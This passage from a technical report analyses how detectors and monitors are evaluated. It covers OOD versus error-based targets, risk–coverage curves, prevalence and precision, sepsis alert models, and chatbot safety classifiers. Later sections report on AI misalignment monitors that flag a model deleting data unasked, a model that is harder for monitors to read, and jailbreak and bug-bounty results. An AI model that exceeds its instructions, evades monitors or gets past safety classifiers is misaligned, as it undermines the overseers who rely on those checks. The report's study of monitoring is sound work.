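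The two definitions agree on images of unknown classes, since the classifier can't label them correctly, but they can disagree on known classes in unfamiliar conditions. Guérin's team brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. A detector that flagged every image would interrupt a correct classification about four times in five at the first brightening step and less than two times in five at the last. There is no clear brightness level at which an image stops being normal, so a researcher who labels images by source has to choose a cutoff.

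### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and his co-authors used three datasets as normal data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They paired each with nine anomaly sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Testing each pairing with two networks gave 54 test conditions.

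They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every image from the anomaly set and none from the normal set, and counted how many classifier errors it caught. In most of the 18 conditions with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on normal images. It did worse with altered images, where it also flagged many images that the classifier had got right. For CIFAR-10 images at the second brightness step, which the experiments used, the accuracy figures imply that 55% of its alarms would be false.

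The 7% of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test. If new-class images are as common as normal ones, the detector misses about 7% of the errors made by a classifier that gets 7.5% of normal images wrong. If only one image in 10,000 is from a new class, it misses nearly 99.9% of the same classifier's errors.

The team then compared six real detectors in pairs across the 54 conditions, once with each definition. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the activations of the training images in each class and flags anything outside. It clearly caught the largest share of classifier errors but had no such lead at catching OOD images. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a simple baseline that uses the classifier's top class probability. Adding ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, helped MSP most visibly when the team counted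 errors. These comparisons set each detector's threshold to maximize its F1 score, which an operator couldn't do without labeled anomalies.

Some later research on monitors uses the error-based definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever the source of the input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft that use cameras to land, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for detecting model errors.

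### The softmax baseline recovers

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers. Four of their eight test sets contain new classes. The others contain known classes: the ImageNet validation images, a newer set of similar images, versions corrupted by noise or blur, and renditions such as sketches and cartoons. In their evaluation, a detector should flag an image only if the classifier gets it wrong.

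The clearest reversal came from changing only the normal data. With all the validation images as normal, as in the older test, MSP's FPR95 (here the share of anomalies missed) on a ResNet-50 classifier was 27.5 percentage points higher than that of GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. With only the correctly classified images as normal, it was 16.6 points lower. A classifier tends to have low confidence in the images it gets wrong. The older test in effect penalized MSP for giving these images low scores, because letting 95% of all validation images pass required a lenient threshold that also let many anomalies pass.

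For their main results, Zhu's team set the threshold so that the detector accepted 99% of the correctly classified training images. They then measured the share of all test images on which the detector either flagged a correct classification or accepted an error. On ResNet-50, MSP had the lowest average over the eight sets, 31.6%, while the Mahalanobis detector averaged 68.1%. On corrupted images alone, the figures were 25.3% and 51.1%.

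Their conclusion that no detector consistently beats MSP by much is fair, but the best choice varies with the classifier. With SENet154, ViM averaged 23.8% and MSP 28.7%, while with the older VGG19, ViM averaged 68.3% and MSP 31.8%. Half the weight in these averages comes from datasets in which the team counted every image as an error. This is doubtful for Places, because an audit found known objects in more than half of the Places images it sampled.

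### The risk–coverage curve

When a detector can reject inputs before they reach the classifier, there is a trade-off between how often the classifier answers and how often it is correct. Coverage is the share of inputs the detector accepts, and risk is the classifier's error rate on those inputs. We draw the risk–coverage curve by sorting the inputs from lowest to highest anomaly score, accepting them one at a time, and plotting risk against coverage after each.

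Suppose there are five inputs in that order, and the classifier gets the third and fifth wrong. The risk is 0 after one input and after two, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The area under the curve (AURC), which *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes as the plain average of these risks, is 0.197. Lower is better. If both errors were at the end of the order, the AURC would be 0.13, the best any detector could do for this classifier. The difference, 0.067, is the excess AURC, which *ValUES* (2024) reports to separate the quality of the scores from the quality of the model.

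If a detector ranks every correct prediction ahead of every error, the risk stays at zero until the correct predictions run out. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) gives the example of an ImageNet classifier with 84% accuracy, for which this happens at 84% coverage.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because some detectors alter the classifier they monitor. A detector that makes the classifier less accurate can raise its own AUROC for detecting errors if the added errors are easy to spot, but AURC also penalizes the added errors. In one of the paper's comparisons, ConfidNet had the better AUROC, but another detector, which averages the outputs of several copies of the network with random units removed, had the better AURC because the averaging also made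 the classifier more accurate.

Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and several kinds of change. These are some of the results for CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer as the classifier:

| Test images | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Known classes, corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
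| Known classes, unseen sub-classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes from SVHN | 0.456 | 0.470 |

An unseen sub-class could be a new breed of dog for a classifier trained on other breeds. The Mahalanobis detector is worse on all the known classes and better on two of the three sets of new ones. Across the benchmark, methods designed for OOD detection did best when the new classes were very unlike the training data, and simple softmax scores were generally at or near the top in the other tests. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger's team removed the known images that the classifier got wrong, so the lower rows measure almost only how well a detector finds new classes.

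They also found that part of MSP's poor reputation may come from rounding. A confident classifier gives many images a top probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and MSP can then no longer rank those images against each other. On CIFAR-10, switching the transformer to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

AURC has the same weakness as AUROC when alarms must be rare. It averages the risk over every coverage from 0 to 100%, but an operator who can check only 1,000 of a million inputs works at 99.9% coverage. If the classifier is wrong on 4% of inputs, even 1,000 correct alarms would lower the risk only from 4.0% to 3.9%.

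### What the scores measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead keep dataset membership as the target, but argue that the usual scores don't measure whether an input comes from another source. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input's activations are unusual, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits.

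Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that help it tell its own classes apart. When Li's team trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the anomalies, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, because the network processed dogs much as it processed cats. Confidence-based scores fail for a different reason, which is that a normal photograph showing several known objects also lowers the classifier's confidence in any one label. These scores separated such photographs from real anomalies with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, they missed over 60% of anomalies on average at the threshold that passes 95% of normal images.

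To estimate how much a better score could help, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both normal images and anomalies, although ordinary detectors are not trained on anomalies. For the largest model and a difficult anomaly set, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect. They call this gap irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier or earlier layers of the network might separate the images better. They could also raise the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over ten points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the activations, but the best directions for one anomaly set made results worse on others.

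A model's uncertainty about an image's label naturally suggests that the predicted label is wrong, but it is a poor sign that the image is out-of-distribution. This may explain why MSP does relatively well when researchers count model errors.

Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that correctly classifies blurred images, or images from a different hospital, to a detector that flags them. Improving detection can conflict with this kind of robustness. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on example anomalies, improved detection on most of their sets of new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

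Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the mathematical version of the argument. If p_ood(x) and p_id(x) are the probability densities of an input x among anomalies and among normal inputs, the score that catches the most anomalies at any false-alarm rate is

s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x).

The classifier's predictions don't appear in it, so a perfect OOD detector needs no information about which predictions are wrong.

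They compare this target with regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. If half of all people see a cat in a blurred photograph and half see a dog, every predictor will disagree with half of them, and regret counts only the error beyond that. Measuring regret requires many human labels per image, and each CIFAR-10 test image has roughly fifty. They ranked fourteen methods twice, by how well their scores identified regret and by how well those scores detected anomalies. The rank correlation between the two was 0.18 for anomalies similar to the normal data and 0.04 for dissimilar ones. Repeating the regret test with newly trained networks gave nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.93), so unstable results don't explain the difference between the two rankings.

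The size of the disagreement is less certain. The correlations were computed from only fourteen methods, and on a set of face photographs with age estimates the two figures were 0.64 and 0.47. Other ways of scoring the predictions on the CIFAR-10 images gave correlations between 0.22 and 0.53. On most of the data, ranking by ordinary prediction error, as in a risk–coverage curve, agreed closely with ranking by regret. This suggests that the main difference is between detecting which dataset an input came from and detecting any kind of error.

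### Where source labels still work better

Counting errors requires a correct answer to compare with. Jaeger and colleagues accept that outlier labels suit anomaly detection when no underlying task is defined. A language model that drafts an email has a task, but many different outputs are acceptable. Where people can grade an output, the grade can replace the label "wrong". *ValUES* does this for systems that outline objects in images, using the overlap between the predicted and the true outline. For open-ended text, somebody would have to choose a grading scheme and the grade that counts as failure, and changing either would change which alarms are false. A label for the source, such as whether a document contains planted instructions, is easier to keep fixed.

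An input can also be worth flagging when the prediction is right. If a camera is slowly going out of focus, alarms raised while the classifier still gets 80% of its images right leave time to repair the camera, but an error-based test would count most of them as false. A prediction may also be right by luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes inputs that look valid and produce a confident output, although the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. The paper proposes discarding such predictions without first checking whether they are accurate.

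These cases don't justify using dataset labels to evaluate a detector for an ordinary classifier whose operator only wants fewer wrong answers. The correct class labels exist in that setting, so researchers can count errors directly. Dataset labels are the better target if an alarm should start a search for a fault, an attack or a new kind of input.

### Two values for prevalence

The choice of target also changes which prevalence to use in Bayes' theorem. Suppose the stream of a million inputs a day contains 100 unusual ones, and the classifier and detector behave as they did in the small example. The classifier then gets 80 of the unusual inputs wrong, along with 4% of the 999,900 ordinary ones.

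| | Unusual inputs as positives | Classifier errors as positives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to flag | 100 | 40,076 |
| Prevalence | 0.01% | 4.0% |
| Correct alarms, out of 50,090 | 95 | 10,075 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 25% |

Counting model errors instead of dataset membership makes precision about a hundred times higher, at 20%, but only 76 of the 10,075 correct alarms concern unusual inputs. The 20% is therefore not evidence that the detector finds rare anomalies. It is still useful if a person relabels every flagged input, because one check in five corrects a model error.

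The detector caught 72% of errors in the small test but catches only 25% in the live stream, although neither the classifier nor the detector has changed. Two thirds of the errors in the test came from unusual inputs, which the detector catches easily, while almost all the errors in the stream come from ordinary ones. Applying Bayes' theorem to the test's 72% and 6.0%, with the correct prevalence of 4%, would therefore give a precision of 33%, when the actual precision is 20%. To avoid this mistake, an operator can measure the detector separately on ordinary errors and on unusual inputs, then combine the counts in the proportions found in the live stream.

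The error rate that Zhu and colleagues use needs the same correction. On this stream the detector makes 40,015 false alarms and misses 30,001 errors, so it is wrong on 7.0% of inputs, while a detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong on 4.0%.

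## Alarm rates observed in deployed detectors

Operators of live detectors seldom publish how many alarms they get. Alarm rates for OOD detectors are especially hard to find in industrial inspection, medical imaging and driving, so most of the evidence comes from other systems that flag rare events, chiefly hospital sepsis warnings and AI chatbot filters. Bayes' theorem applies to those systems in the same way, but developers trained them on labeled examples of what they should flag, so their error rates can't be used to predict those of a detector trained without anomalies.

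### Anomaly detection in computer networks

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors after years of research. Their first reason was that an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, while a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. Axelsson had made the arithmetical part of this argument ten years earlier. They also noted that network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that unusual traffic is common and mostly harmless. An alarm shows only that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Training data and realistic tests are also scarce, partly because organizations don't like to share their traffic. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to give each detector a narrow task. They argued from experience and did not report measured alarm rates.

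Facade, which Google uses to catch employees who misuse their access, is the closest thing to a deployed OOD detector with a published record. *Facade* (2024) describes a system that learns only from logs of past activity, without examples of attacks. It compares each action, such as opening a document or querying a database, with what the user and the user's peers have accessed before. Its developers report an extremely low false-positive rate and believe it is the first detector of its kind precise enough for a large organization. This is Google's assessment of its own system, and even a very low rate can produce many false alarms if the logs are large enough.

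Yang, Chen and colleagues found in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that earlier research had relied on user studies and done little to measure alerts, even for ordinary security tools. They worked with a security operations center to collect and analyze its alerts. Precision calculated from such a log depends on which of the three categories in their title count as correct alarms.

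*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring by detectors that check machine learning systems for changes in their input data. Detectors with acceptable nominal false-positive rates can still raise frequent alerts because they test many features repeatedly. A detector that tests 50 features once a day at a false-alarm rate of 5% raises about 75 false alerts in 30 days. In the simulation, correcting for the number of tests substantially reduced false alarms but often also reduced detection of real changes.

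### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a classifier trained on past cases. Sepsis is also much more common than the anomalies in the running example.

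*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 181 per 1,000, and missed 1,709 of the septic ones. It therefore caught 33% of the sepsis cases, with a false-alarm rate of 17% and a precision of 12%. Flagging the same number of hospitalizations at random would have given a precision of about 6.6%.

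Many of the correct alerts came too late to matter or gave the staff no new information. Only 183 of the 843 septic patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time. The alert might therefore have improved care for about one in 38 alerted patients.

According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the Michigan team had used a low threshold, which produces more false positives. But with an AUROC of 0.63, a stricter threshold would help little. In the model with two bell curves, a threshold strict enough to miss 90% of septic patients would raise precision only from 12% to about 15%. The same article mentions a study of about 11,500 patients that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Low precision doesn't rule out such a benefit if checking a patient takes little effort.

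In Epic's own tests at three sites, the AUROC had been between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Labeling may explain part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, and that hospitals bill for it inconsistently.

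### The second version at five health systems

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60% of septic patients.

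| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | about 190 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | about 150 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | about 80 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | about 50 | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest false-alarm rate, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, the same error rates would give a precision of about 50%. Catching 60% of septic patients also took different thresholds at different sites, such as a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

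Higher prevalence doesn't always bring higher precision, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, with one threshold for all patients. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34, yet precision was 14% in the older group and 23% in the younger, because the model wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and only 0.8% of the younger ones. It also caught only 35% of the younger patients with sepsis, compared with 67% of the older ones.

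All these figures are per patient, however many alerts each patient triggers. On this basis, Tuttle's team found an AUROC of 0.86, about 140 flagged patients per 1,000 hospitalizations and a precision of 14.5%. When they looked at the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

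The drop has been attributed partly to an uneven comparison in the usual method, which takes a septic patient's highest score from the last eight hours before onset but everyone else's highest score from the whole stay. This method doesn't count alerts that come too early in a septic patient's stay as false alarms. In the four-system study, hourly analysis lowered the AUROC much less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Precision in that study was just as low, at 3% to 5%.

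### Safety classifiers on chatbot traffic

AI developers publish a few alarm rates for the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless text, so they are not OOD detectors. The first three rows of the table come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the rest come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

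| System | What the rate measures | Alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype attacked in an invitation-only bug-bounty program | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 440 |
| Improved version | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 17 |
| Version for chemical weapons only | extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.8 |
| "Last generation" system | production traffic refused | 0.73 |
| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | production traffic refused | 0.38 |
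| The same idea in two stages | production traffic refused | 0.36 |
| "Production-grade" system | queries flagged, December 2025 | 0.50 |

The last figure, a flag rate of 0.05%, comes from a shadow deployment in which the classifiers scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list in their table for the previous generation. They also compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, an apparent eightfold improvement, but the 2025 figure counted extra refusals per conversation, for a classifier with a different list of forbidden topics, and rested on about 19 conversations. Sampling error alone gives that figure a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

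These rates also show how well a threshold can carry over to live traffic. The team set the thresholds of the "last generation" system and the first combined classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On production traffic, they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. An operator who relied on WildChat to predict the production rate would have made the harmless mistake of overestimating it, by a factor of up to 2.6.

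Some of the flagged queries may be real attempts to get help with a weapon, so the flag rate is not the same as the false-alarm rate. Anthropic has published neither the precision nor the prevalence, but there can't be more correct alarms than real attempts, so precision is at most the prevalence divided by the flag rate. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt, at most 20% of the alarms could be correct, and if one in a million were, the limit would be 0.2%.

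The production-grade system keeps its flag rate low by checking some queries twice. A low-compute classifier that runs on the model's activations sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 get the second check and 500 are refused.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has broader safeguards. Anthropic's early figures show that they diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, or fewer than 50 per 1,000, to a less capable model. Tech Jack Solutions, which reported the figure, notes that it had not been independently verified. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's forecast that a separate restriction on requests about developing advanced language models would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 0.3 per 1,000.

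Average alarm rates like these can hide much higher rates for a few users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports one outside test of Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, in which counting the safeguards' refusals as failures cut accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56%. Exam questions differ from live traffic, but they resemble a biologist's requests more than the average user's. Anthropic knew about this uneven effect and launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged misuse potentially catastrophic.

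### Finding the misses

Precision is easier to measure on a live stream than recall, because an operator only has to review a random sample of alarms and count how many are real. If 48 of 400 are real, the estimated precision is 12%, give or take about three percentage points. Finding missed anomalies requires reviewing inputs that raised no alarm.

Hospitals have an advantage here because their records eventually show which patients had sepsis, whether or not the model flagged them, but the records are imperfect. In the four-system study, a patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. This left out untreated cases, and an alert could count as correct because it had prompted a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also excluded patients who became septic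 within the first hour without a blood count, when the model has no reliable score. In Michigan, they were 30% of all septic patients, so the 60% detection rate amounts to about 42% of everyone with sepsis.

A chatbot operator gets no such record, and random sampling is nearly useless when anomalies are rare. At one anomaly per 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing any. If the sample contains none, the operator can conclude only that prevalence is probably below 0.3% (by the rule of three), which is 30 times the true value. Finding missed anomalies among the unflagged inputs is even harder, because the detector has already removed most of the anomalies. The activation-distance detector misses five anomalies among about 950,000 unflagged inputs, so a reviewer would have to read about 190,000 of them to find one, which would take more than 3,000 hours at a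 minute each.

Reviewers find missed anomalies faster if they sample more heavily just below the threshold. If the operator uses the stricter threshold, the detector catches 58 of the day's 100 anomalies. Of the 42 it misses, 37 are in the band of roughly 49,000 inputs that only the looser threshold would flag. A reviewer finds one anomaly per 1,300 inputs in that band, compared with one per 24,000 among all unflagged inputs. To estimate the total number of missed anomalies in the band, the operator multiplies the number found by the size of the band and divides by the size of the sample. The other five missed anomalies score like ordinary inputs, so sampling the band doesn't find them. If the detector couldn't distinguish a new kind of anomaly from ordinary inputs at all, nearly every miss would fall outside the band.

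A second source of reports can reveal some of the anomalies a detector misses. If customers complain about 20 harmful inputs and the detector had flagged 12 of them, its detection rate for such inputs is about 60%, with a standard error of 11 points. The estimate is too high if people tend to notice the same anomalies as the detector. Operators can also plant anomalies or hire people to attack the system. Cunningham's team counted one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by hired attackers. This is evidence about determined attackers, but it doesn't give the share of real misuse that the classifier misses.

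A detector's labels for its own stream cannot replace review. Some detectors adapt by storing the most anomalous-looking inputs as examples of anomalies. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows mathematically how this can go wrong when anomalies are rare and arrive in bursts. Most batches then contain only normal inputs, so the detector stores unusual normal inputs and flags more like them. Above a critical level, these errors reinforce each other and the false-alarm rate can jump.

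### Working backwards from the alarm rate

An operator who knows a detector's error rates might hope to get the prevalence without reviewing anything. The alarm rate is the sum of true and false alarms, π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and solving for π gives

prevalence = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

With the exact counts from the first Michigan study, the formula returns the true prevalence of 6.6%, which is guaranteed when every rate comes from the same patients. But the alarm rate was 18.1% and the false-alarm rate 17.1%, so the result depends on a difference of one percentage point. If the hospital had assumed a false-alarm rate of 16%, the estimate would have been 12.5%. At 18% it would have been 0.8%, and at 19% negative.

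The formula can't give a useful estimate of prevalence when anomalies are rarer. In the running example, the alarm rate is 5.009% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so anomalies raise the alarm rate by only 0.009 percentage points. An operator who measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 normal inputs would know it only to within about 0.4 points. The estimated prevalence could then fall anywhere from −0.5% to +0.5%, when the true value is 0.01%. Reducing the error to the size of the prevalence would take more than 20 million inputs confirmed as normal, and even then a slight drift in the stream would make the estimate wrong.

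Reviewed alarms give a better estimate, because

prevalence = alarm rate × precision / detection rate.

A random sample of 5,270 of the day's 50,090 alarms should include about ten real anomalies, enough to estimate precision to within a factor of about two. Reviewing the sample takes 88 hours at one minute per alarm. The formula still requires the detection rate, but an operator who doesn't know it can use 100% to get a low-end estimate of how common anomalies are.

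### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

All of this assumes that reviewers judge correctly, and frequent false alarms may make them worse at it. Alert fatigue is a concern in the sepsis studies, but they count alerts and don't measure how clinicians respond. Experiments on security alerts have measured people's responses. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, described in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants first practiced on simulated alarms, of which either 52% or 12% were real threats. All of them then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had practiced on the 12% set caught fewer threats and mistook more false alarms for threats.

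This suggests that the harm goes beyond ignoring alarms, since reviewers who had only become more skeptical would have made fewer mistakes of the second kind. In the same paper's email experiment, people became worse at detecting malicious messages as these became rarer. The decline was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in the share of malicious messages would reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Neither experiment tested a rate nearly as low as one real alarm in 527.

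Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute cut the number of alerts substantially but left precision low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUROC in their hourly analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come just before sepsis began.

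## How papers and developers report detectors, and what a safety report needs

Outsiders have to rely on what a detector's developers publish to predict how many alarms it will raise and how many of those will be correct. Papers and safety reports often omit at least one of the figures needed for this prediction.

### What papers report

In 2023, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues briefly reviewed how researchers evaluate OOD detectors for images. Every paper they found reported AUROC, and most added an error rate at one threshold. Some papers didn't specify which class was positive, so readers can't tell whether that error rate counts misses or false alarms.

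Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. Only four reported AUROC or another measure that covers all thresholds. The others reported results at a single threshold or no numbers at all. In the test sets with both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. At 86.3%, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 86.3% and an F1 score of 0.93. Eight evaluations tested some change in the data, such as unseen tasks, but only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

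The audit was not a systematic review. Abbasi's team followed no registered search protocol and may have missed relevant papers. Even if the eleven were a random sample, finding none that varied the share of attacks would be consistent with as many as 24% of all such evaluations doing so.

Published advice can also mislead developers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recommends evaluating safety classifiers with metrics such as F1, precision, recall and AUROC. On a balanced test set, a detector can score very well on all four even if most of its alarms would be false in use, so precision and F1 are useful to an operator only when reported with a stated prevalence.

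### What developers disclose about their monitors

AI developers describe a model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a misalignment monitor, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. An alarm can pause or end the conversation. The card's description of the monitor gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of alarms. OpenAI calls the thresholds "conservative", which could mean that the monitor intervenes on slight suspicion or only on strong evidence.

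The card does report laboratory tests of similar monitors, summarized by g-mean², which is usually the detection rate multiplied by the share of normal inputs that pass. This metric doesn't depend on prevalence, and it favors lenient thresholds even when anomalies are rare. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the activation-distance detector scores 0.90, although its precision on the million-input day is 0.19%. At a 0.01% false-alarm rate, its precision rises to 25%, but its score falls to 0.33.

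OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor flag severe misbehavior. The monitor flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter public summary, reports roughly half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra but omits the counts.

The size of the improvement in behavior depends on error rates that the comparison doesn't include. If 17 flags in each run were false alarms, the real cases fell from 56 to 17, which is a proportionally larger drop than the drop in flags. But the card reports that GPT-6 Astra is generally harder for monitors to read, partly because it writes out less of its reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of the severe cases for the older model and 42% for the newer one, both models misbehaved equally often. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would explain part of the drop in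 flags.

The card's clearest pair of error rates comes from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that tested whether each model and its safeguards refused dangerous biology requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and 4.7% of the harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and about 1%. The newer system misses fewer dangerous requests, but its ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate is about 18, compared with about 66 for the older one. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest resembled the harmless test requests, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's refusals would be correct, compared with 6.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The additional false alarms may be worth accepting if a miss could be catastrophic.

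Anthropic has disclosed more about live traffic. It reported that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without its first Constitutional Classifiers and 4.4% with them. The figure without classifiers matters because a model refuses some requests on its own, and those refusals shouldn't be attributed to a guard. For the newer version, Cunningham and colleagues published the flag rate on production traffic but not the share of flags that were correct.

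| System | Detection | Alarms or refusals | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment monitor for users of GPT-6 Astra | no rate at its thresholds | not given | not given |
| Monitor on replayed coding tasks | not given | 0.063% of tasks flagged as severe | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, SecureBio's test | 82.9% | 4.7% of harmless requests | not given |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 95.6% of automated attacks stopped | 0.38% extra refusals on live traffic | not given |
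| Constitutional Classifiers++ | vulnerabilities per attack attempt | 0.05% of live queries flagged | not given |

The nearest thing to a precision figure is OpenAI's statement about its highest severity level, which it reserves for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says every alarm at this level has been either a false positive or part of a synthetic test. So no alarm at this level in real use has been correct so far, which is what Bayes' theorem would lead us to expect for something extremely rare.

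### What a safety report should state

A report should first state the unit being scored, such as a message, a step or a whole session. The unit can vary within one product. According to OpenAI, requests through one of its interfaces can arrive without a conversation identifier, so the monitor can't join them into a full record. An error rate per conversation would not apply to those requests.

A safety report should state how it counts refusals, along with the unit it counts. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models can screen biological sequences for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Counting refusals as alarms instead of leaving them out changed the detection rate by a factor of about ten. The choice mattered less for the Claude-based monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, where leaving out refusals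 lowered the false-alarm rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

A safety report also needs to state the source and mix of its normal data. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how much more often guards block harmful prompts than harmless ones. For a guard that reads both text and other media, the gap was 85 percentage points with ordinary harmless prompts and 23 points with harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 62 points higher on the harmful-looking prompts. Two text-only guards had no false alarms when the same kinds of prompts arrived outside the text channel, but they also blocked none of the harmful ones, so a report needs to give the false-alarm rate together with the detection rate measured under the same conditions.

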